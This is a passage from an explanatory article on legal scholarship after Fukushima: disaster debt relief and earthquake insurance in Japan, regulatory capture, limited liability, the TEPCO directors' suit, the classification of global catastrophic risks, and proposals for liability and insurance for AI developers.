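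Japanese politicians argued mostly in terms of distributive fairness, but fairness could also be used to oppose relief. After the 1995 Kobe earthquake, the government refused special financial aid on the grounds that it should treat all victims equally. Parliament created the housing grants only three years later, after a mass petition.

Arguments based on government failure had even less effect. Weitzdörfer and Beard draw on a 2018 study by Weitzdörfer and Elisa Hörhager, which compared how China and Japan protect disaster victims. In Japan, people generally saw the tsunami as a natural event that recurs on that coast, and the nuclear accident as the fault of TEPCO and its regulators. Some critics blamed officials for inadequate sea walls and for failing to evacuate children in time, but these disputes stayed local. A family blaming the government would also have to show that better planning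 would have saved its house. The plaintiffs who sued the state over Fukushima lost in the Supreme Court on a similar question.

Both arguments require the state to decide which victims deserve help, and Weitzdörfer and Beard describe five dilemmas that this creates. The first is how to treat tsunami victims compared with nuclear victims. Nuclear evacuees could in theory claim the full value of a contaminated house from TEPCO. Families who lost a house to the tsunami were no less deserving, but they received only a small grant because no company was liable for their loss.

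The second dilemma concerns insurance. If the state pays the debts of uninsured owners, people who paid premiums for decades may feel cheated, and fewer people will buy insurance next time. But the state helped design an insurance product that covers at most half the loss. The third dilemma is between companies and private borrowers. Saving a large employer protects local jobs but may mainly benefit its wealthy owners. The fourth is between borrowers and lenders. Banks knew as well as homeowners that an earthquake could destroy the house securing a loan, yet borrowers generally had the duty to insure it.

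The fifth dilemma is between owners and renters. Owners had more to lose and received more, but renters are often more vulnerable after a disaster. This dilemma looks easier to resolve than the others, since parliament could raise the grant for renters. The other four are stronger evidence that what people deserve is a poor guide to relief, because both sides in each have a reasonable claim.

Weitzdörfer and Beard therefore choose the precautionary framing. Someone with a double loan will predictably either fall further into debt or be unable to help rebuild the local economy, and the state can act on that knowledge without first ranking victims by merit. They borrow the idea from environmental and safety law, which already requires governments to prevent foreseeable harm. They note that Japan has applied it to earthquake science since the 1890s but hardly at all to household finances.

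American evidence supports the claim that the second disaster is preventable. Keys, Ng and colleagues (2024) studied a federal programme that lends to households with uninsured disaster damage. Applicants whose debts were below 40% of their income were more likely to be approved, so the researchers could compare similar households on either side of that threshold. Getting a loan cut the likelihood of bankruptcy over the next three years by 61%. The finding matters most for people whom banks refuse, and it suggests that new credit on fair terms can prevent harm even when it adds to a family's debt.

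A government that takes precautions against further harm must still choose whom to help. It could argue that rescuing a regional bank or a large employer prevents more harm than rescuing a family, which would justify much of what Weitzdörfer and Beard criticise. To answer this argument, they would need to show how much harm each kind of relief prevents, but they concede that the knock-on effects "may not be easily calculable".

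### Insurance before the next disaster

Most of Weitzdörfer and Beard's proposals aim to increase insurance coverage before a disaster. They would keep the state's subsidies but let premiums vary with local risk, instead of being uniform across a prefecture, so that buyers and banks could see what it costs to live on an exposed coast. Owners could buy earthquake cover separately from fire insurance, and the law would either require it or enrol them unless they opted out. Lenders would qualify for future subsidies and bailouts only if they had insisted on insured loans. They would also lose their prior claim on insurance payouts unless they had paid the premiums or made insurance a condition of the mortgage.

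Billings and colleagues (2022) provide some support for compulsory insurance in *Let the Rich Be Flooded*. They found evidence that mandatory flood insurance reduced the financial shock to homeowners after Hurricane Harvey struck Texas in 2017. Where no mandate applied, bankruptcies among owners with poor access to credit rose 20% in flooded blocks compared with areas that stayed dry, despite federal grants and deferred repayments.

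Two of the proposals conflict. If lenders make insurance a condition of the mortgage so that they can qualify for state aid, the exception restores their claim on the payout. The hypothetical household would then be in the situation shown in the fourth row of the table, with a smaller old debt but no money to rebuild. A rule reserving part of every payout for rebuilding would avoid this.

The government objected to debt relief mainly on the grounds of property rights. Shozaburo Jimi, the financial services minister, argued in 2011 that banks lend out their customers' deposits, so cancelling loans would infringe the depositors' constitutional rights. This is a serious argument against forced write-offs, but it does not apply to voluntary workouts or insurance. It also would not have prevented the state from buying home loans at a fair price, as public bodies did with company loans. The obstacle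 to buying home loans was the cost to taxpayers.

Debt relief can also seem unfair to victims without loans. Suppose the invented household's neighbour had paid off an identical house the year before. The neighbour lost just as much, but gets nothing from a scheme that forgives the household 10 million yen of debt. The precautionary reply is that the neighbour can borrow again and the indebted household may not be able to. This justifies treating them differently, but it will not feel fair to someone who saved for decades to clear a mortgage. Insurance avoids much of the problem because it pays owners according to what they lost, whether or not they had borrowed.

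Compulsory insurance would also largely solve the problem of relief discouraging people from insuring, though an opt-out system would solve it only partly. The cost to poor households is a harder problem. Risk-based premiums would be highest in fishing towns, where many families need to live near the water. Weitzdörfer and Beard accept that relying on private cover could leave the poor unprotected, so they want to keep the subsidies. But the subsidies would have to depend on income, because a general discount for risky areas would hide the price signal they want to create.

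### Later earthquakes

Japan has made the workout guidelines permanent. Since April 2016, a new version has covered any natural disaster for which the authorities invoke the Disaster Relief Act. According to the Financial Services Agency's *Do You Know the Guidelines for Debt Workouts by Victims of Natural Disasters?*, borrowers get free help from a lawyer or other expert and can keep their house or land by paying its assessed value, in instalments if necessary. In December 2020 the guidelines were extended to people who could not pay their debts because of the Covid-19 pandemic.

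Few victims have used the new version either. According to the Financial Services Agency, experts had taken on 1,492 natural-disaster cases by 30 June 2025. Of these, 626 had ended in a workout and 192 were still open. Almost half of the closed cases therefore succeeded, which suggests the procedure works reasonably well for those who reach an expert. But the 1,492 cases come from more than nine years of disasters across the country, and only slightly exceed the 1,373 that borrowers filed after 3/11 alone.

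The guidelines remain voluntary, and some lenders have not followed them properly. After a typhoon in October 2019, local bar associations complained about some moneylenders. In *On the Operation of the Guidelines for Debt Workouts by Victims of Natural Disasters* (March 2020), the Japan Financial Services Association reminded its members to train their branch staff.

Publicity for the guidelines has also been slow. The earthquake that struck the Noto Peninsula, on the Sea of Japan coast, on 1 January 2024 destroyed 6,425 homes and half-destroyed 23,892 (National Federation of Credit Guarantee Corporations, 2025). The regional finance bureau did not advertise the guidelines in the local newspaper until 30 September, nearly nine months later, and television and radio advertisements followed over the autumn and winter (Hokuriku Finance Bureau, 2025). Weitzdörfer and Beard had identified the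 same weakness after 3/11.

Earthquake insurance has spread since 2011, but take-up was still under 30% in 2016, so most owners depended on grants and on their lender's goodwill. When another earthquake hit Kumamoto in 2026, the body that runs the guidelines invited victims to apply for workouts, with no court fee for applications filed by 30 June 2029.

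## From Fukushima to extreme technological risks

Besides studying compensation and debt relief after disasters, Weitzdörfer asked why the people in charge of a dangerous technology fail to prevent an accident they have been warned about. He looked for the answer in the nuclear industry's relations with its regulator and in the legal form of the companies that run the plants.

### A regulator too close to the industry

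Weitzdörfer gave a workshop talk on nuclear power and regulatory capture. Capture can happen without bribes. A power company may have billions of yen at stake in a safety rule, while a single resident has little reason to study the draft, so officials hear mostly from the company. They also rely on the company for technical data, and some hope to work there one day.

Japan's system of nuclear regulation before 2011 made regulatory capture likely. The agency that supervised reactors belonged to the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power, and retired officials often took jobs with the power companies. A parliamentary commission reported in 2012 that the agency and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the plant could cut off all its electricity. The commission called the accident man-made and blamed collusion among the government, the regulators and TEPCO.

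In September 2012 the government replaced the agency with a new Nuclear Regulation Authority, attached to the environment ministry. This separated the supervision of nuclear power from its promotion, but the new authority still depends on operators for much of its data. In September 2026 Chubu Electric withdrew its application to restart the Hamaoka plant, on the Pacific coast south-west of Tokyo, after a scandal over falsified data. The data concerned earthquakes (Hindustan Times, *Two top execs at scandal-hit nuclear plant operator resign*, 2026), and the company's chairman and president resigned (J-CAST News, *Data Fraud at the Hamaoka Nuclear Plant and 1.2 Billion Yen in Overcharging*, 2026). Because operators can mislead even an independent regulator, their own reasons for taking care still matter.

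### Limited liability

In 2021, ten years after the accident, Weitzdörfer and the nuclear engineer Denia Djokić wrote about nuclear safety for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. According to CSER's summary of the article, the lessons people draw from Fukushima still focus on safety culture and regulatory oversight, but the executive decisions that failed to prevent the disaster also show the need to re-examine corporations, the legal entities that most often produce nuclear power.

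One reason to re-examine them is limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose no more than they invested. The American legal scholar J. Mark Ramseyer had already argued in *Why Power Companies Build Nuclear Reactors on Fault Lines* (2012) that TEPCO built its reactors as it did because it would never have had to pay the full cost of a meltdown.

Suppose a firm worth 100 runs a plant with a 1% chance of causing harm of 1,000. A precaution costing 5 would remove the risk. Society would benefit, since spending 5 avoids an expected loss of 10, but the shareholders would not. Without the precaution, they have a 99% chance of keeping 100 and a 1% chance of losing it all, so their shares are worth 99 on average. With the precaution, their shares are worth 95. They are 4 better off if the firm takes the risk.

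More generally, let *p* be the chance of an accident, *H* the harm and *A* the firm's assets, where *A* is smaller than *H*. Removing the risk is worth *pH* to society but only *pA* to shareholders. Any precaution that costs between *pA* and *pH* (between 1 and 10 in the example) therefore makes society richer but shareholders poorer.

A government rescue that leaves shareholders with something weakens the incentive further. Insurance strengthens it if the cover is large enough. The table uses TEPCO's proportions, with an 80% fall in share price after the accident and compulsory security of about 5% of net assets. It also assumes that insurers charge a premium equal to the expected loss and stop charging it once the firm takes the precaution.

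| Arrangement | What the precaution saves the shareholders | Do they gain by paying 5 for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Limited liability, no insurance | 1 | No |
| The same, but a rescue leaves shareholders a fifth of their investment | 0.8 | No |
| Limited liability with compulsory insurance of 5 | 1.05 | No |
| Limited liability with compulsory insurance of 1,000 | 10 | Yes |

Only the last arrangement works, and private insurers do not sell nuclear cover on that scale. Lawmakers in many countries have done the opposite. They limited what nuclear firms could owe in order to attract private companies, as Miyazaki (2021) explains in *Nuclear Compensation*. Japan's 1961 Act sets no such limit, but company law has much the same effect once the damage exceeds the operator's assets.

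Limited liability cannot be the whole explanation. A Soviet state enterprise with no shareholders ran Chernobyl. The Onagawa plant, north of Fukushima and closer to the epicentre, belonged to a company under the same law as TEPCO, but its builders had put it on higher ground and it survived the tsunami. The argument shows only that TEPCO's owners had little financial reason to demand more caution from their managers, not that anyone at TEPCO reasoned like the shareholders in the example.

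It is also unclear who should run nuclear plants instead. A state operator could not so easily leave others to pay for an accident, but the government would then both own and supervise the plant, which invites regulatory capture. Japan has been in roughly this position with TEPCO since 2012, when the public compensation fund took control of the company.

### The shareholders' suit

Another option is to keep the company and hold its directors liable for bad decisions. A group of TEPCO shareholders has been trying to do this since 2011. They had formed an anti-nuclear movement after a pump failed at one of the company's Fukushima plants in 1989, and had been submitting proposals at shareholders' meetings ever since.

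They used a derivative suit, in which shareholders sue directors on the company's behalf and any money goes to the company. In November 2011 they asked TEPCO's auditors to sue, and when the auditors did not, the shareholders sued in the Tokyo District Court in March 2012, according to the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center (CNIC), an anti-nuclear organisation, in *News Watch*. Such suits are rare in Japan. Plaintiffs cannot force a company to hand over documents as they can in the United States, but the publicity around Fukushima had revealed much of the evidence.

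On 13 July 2022 the court ordered four former directors to pay TEPCO 13.321 trillion yen. About 7.08 trillion was for compensation to victims, 4.62 trillion for decontamination and related measures, and 1.62 trillion for decommissioning. The judgment, published by the Courts of Japan (2022), added interest of 5% a year from June 2017, or about 666 billion yen annually. The four included the former chairman, Tsunehisa Katsumata, and the former president, Masataka Shimizu. Fortune (2022) reported that the court found a fifth executive, Akio Komori, not responsible.

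Both courts that have heard the case concentrated on a long-term assessment, published by the government's earthquake research body in 2002, that implied a serious tsunami risk for the plant. The legal scholar Yoichiro Hamabe writes in *Focusing on ESG Could Prevent Disasters Like Fukushima* (2025) that the District Court considered the assessment scientifically credible. It held that directors of a company that could cause such damage owe a heightened duty of care, which goes beyond obeying the regulations. The four had known of the warning but passed it on for more study, delaying any protection by at least two years. The shareholders argued that the company could have prevented the accident through measures such as putting an emergency power source on higher ground, according to the Taipei Times (2025).

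The Tokyo High Court cancelled the award on 6 June 2025. It also dismissed the shareholders' appeal, in which they had raised their claim to 23.4 trillion yen, according to the Courts of Japan. The judges regarded the assessment as one opinion among several. They found the directors' inaction understandable because seismologists disagreed about the assessment and the government's Central Disaster Prevention Council had not used it in its plans. Three months earlier, the Supreme Court had taken a similar view of the assessment and upheld the acquittal of two of the same executives on criminal charges. Hamabe objects that a civil claim requires less proof than a criminal charge.

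The High Court's approach is hard to reconcile with the arithmetic of rare disasters. In the example, a 1% chance of harm justifies spending up to 10, but a court that asks whether the disaster was a realistic prospect could excuse the firm from spending anything. Evidence about rare events is nearly always disputed, and official plans tend to lag behind it. But directors also receive many warnings of disasters that never happen, whereas the District Court was judging a warning already known to be right. If the firm in the example received 20 equally disputed warnings and spent 5 on each, it would use up everything it owns.

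The company-law scholar Gen Goto objects more broadly that awards on this scale deter directors from taking useful risks. In the example, a director afraid of personal ruin might spend 15 of the company's money to remove an expected harm of 10, or turn down a worthwhile project. Hamabe doubts that directors as a group would react this way. He points out that owners of small Japanese businesses often go bankrupt along with their companies, and he thinks the High Court's ruling is more dangerous because directors may conclude that nobody will ever hold them responsible. Goto's objection seems stronger for ordinary companies, where shareholders bear most of the loss if a gamble fails. At a nuclear plant, much of the loss falls on other people, and liability is meant to deter some risks.

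Personal liability also adds almost nothing to the money available for victims. Split equally, the 2022 award came to more than 3.3 trillion yen per director, which no individual could pay. The threat of losing everything may still make directors careful.

The shareholders appealed to the Supreme Court, which does not appear to have ruled yet. Katsumata died in October 2024, and his heirs took his place in the suit, according to NEI Magazine.

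### Classifying global catastrophic risks

At CSER, Weitzdörfer and his colleagues studied far larger disasters. *Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) proposed breaking each scenario into three parts, rather than listing risks by cause, such as an asteroid, a pandemic or a nuclear war, as researchers often do. Weitzdörfer is the third of the paper's six authors. Open Book Publishers reprinted it in 2024 as *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risk*.

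The first part of the classification is the critical system that fails, something people need to survive or to keep civilisation going, such as the food supply. The second is the mechanism that spreads the harm around the world. The third is why people failed to prevent or limit the harm. Avin and colleagues allow a scenario to have several entries under each heading.

Suppose a laboratory engineers a dangerous virus and it escapes. The critical systems affected are the human body, which the virus attacks first, and then health care and the food supply, as hospitals fill up and food deliveries falter because drivers are ill. The virus spreads by copying itself, and air travel carries it between continents. The third heading covers a technician's mistake, the laboratory inspectors' failure to catch earlier ones, and the government's decision to hide the first cases from its neighbours. The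 table classifies this scenario alongside two other global ones and the Fukushima accident.

| Scenario | Critical systems | Spread | Failures of prevention or mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escaped engineered virus | Human body, health care, food supply | Infection, air travel | Poor laboratory safety, weak inspection, concealment |
| Very large volcanic eruption | Sunlight for crops, food supply | Particles high in the atmosphere | Too little stored food, bans on food exports |
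| Nuclear war | Cities, sunlight for crops, food supply | Alliances, smoke high in the atmosphere | Failed diplomacy, false alarms, too little stored food |
| Fukushima accident | Local health, housing and farming | Mostly regional | Regulatory capture, limited liability, ignored warnings |

The eruption and the war have different causes, but both could block sunlight and ruin harvests around the world. A government that stored food would be better prepared for either. Showing this kind of overlap is the method's main practical use, since a list organised by cause would place the two far apart, and different experts would probably handle them. On its page about the paper, CSER also recommends the classification for finding gaps in knowledge and gathering new information as it appears.

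Law is relevant mostly to the last column of the table. Licensing rules determine how closely inspectors look at a laboratory, and liability rules affect how much its owners spend on safety. Law can also slow the spread of an outbreak. The International Health Regulations require a government to notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of concluding that an outbreak may be an international emergency, although the organisation has little power to punish governments that fail to do so.

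The Fukushima row shows how far Weitzdörfer's research on Japan applies to extreme technological risks. The accident had no mechanism that could have spread severe harm worldwide, so it provides little evidence for the second column. It provides detailed evidence for the third, because regulatory capture and limited liability could also affect a company that makes viruses or runs another hazardous technology. The classification is less useful for setting priorities, because it doesn't estimate how likely a scenario is or how much each failure contributes to it, and investigators can find a long list of failures after any disaster.

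Disaster researchers commonly distinguish a hazard, such as a flood, from people's exposure to it and from their vulnerability, the weaknesses that let it hurt them. In *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (2018), the legal scholars Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Cedervall Lauta and Matthijs Maas argue that work on existential risk has concentrated on hazards and neglected exposure and vulnerability. They warn that a civilisation could also collapse through slow, ordinary failures, with no single dramatic cause.

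In both approaches, a disaster depends on more than the event that sets it off. Avin and colleagues start from a scenario and ask why nobody stopped it, while Liu and his co-authors ask what is already fragile, whichever threat comes first. The mortgages on the tsunami coast fit the vulnerability approach of Liu and his co-authors well, since an earthquake or a fire could have left families with the same debts. Weitzdörfer and Beard's precautionary framing, in which the state should prevent such foreseeable harm, is also closer to this approach than to the 2018 classification.

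### Artificial intelligence

Weitzdörfer has written very little about AI. His main links to the subject are the 2016 CSER conference, the Hagen course and the classification, which covers dangerous technologies in general. He does not appear to have published a position on how dangerous AI is or how governments should regulate it. In his interview with Carey, he said that nuclear war would probably be the "most existential and largest scale issue" a policymaker could think of.

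Others have proposed nuclear liability as a model for AI. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Cristian Trout argues that developers of the most advanced models should bear strict and exclusive liability for catastrophes, up to a limit, and should have to insure against that liability. The 1961 Act is similar but sets no limit. Insurance covers losses up to the sum insured, but victims would still face an operator that cannot pay for anything above it. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Trout addresses that problem by proposing that the state cover the losses and charge developers a fee in advance, based on experts' estimates of the risk. In the earlier example, a fee of 10 that fell to zero once the firm took the precaution would make spending 5 worthwhile, even though the firm could never pay for the harm itself. But the fee has to reflect the real risk.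 If the experts estimated a 1% chance at 0.1%, the fee would be 1, and the firm would again save money by skipping the precaution.
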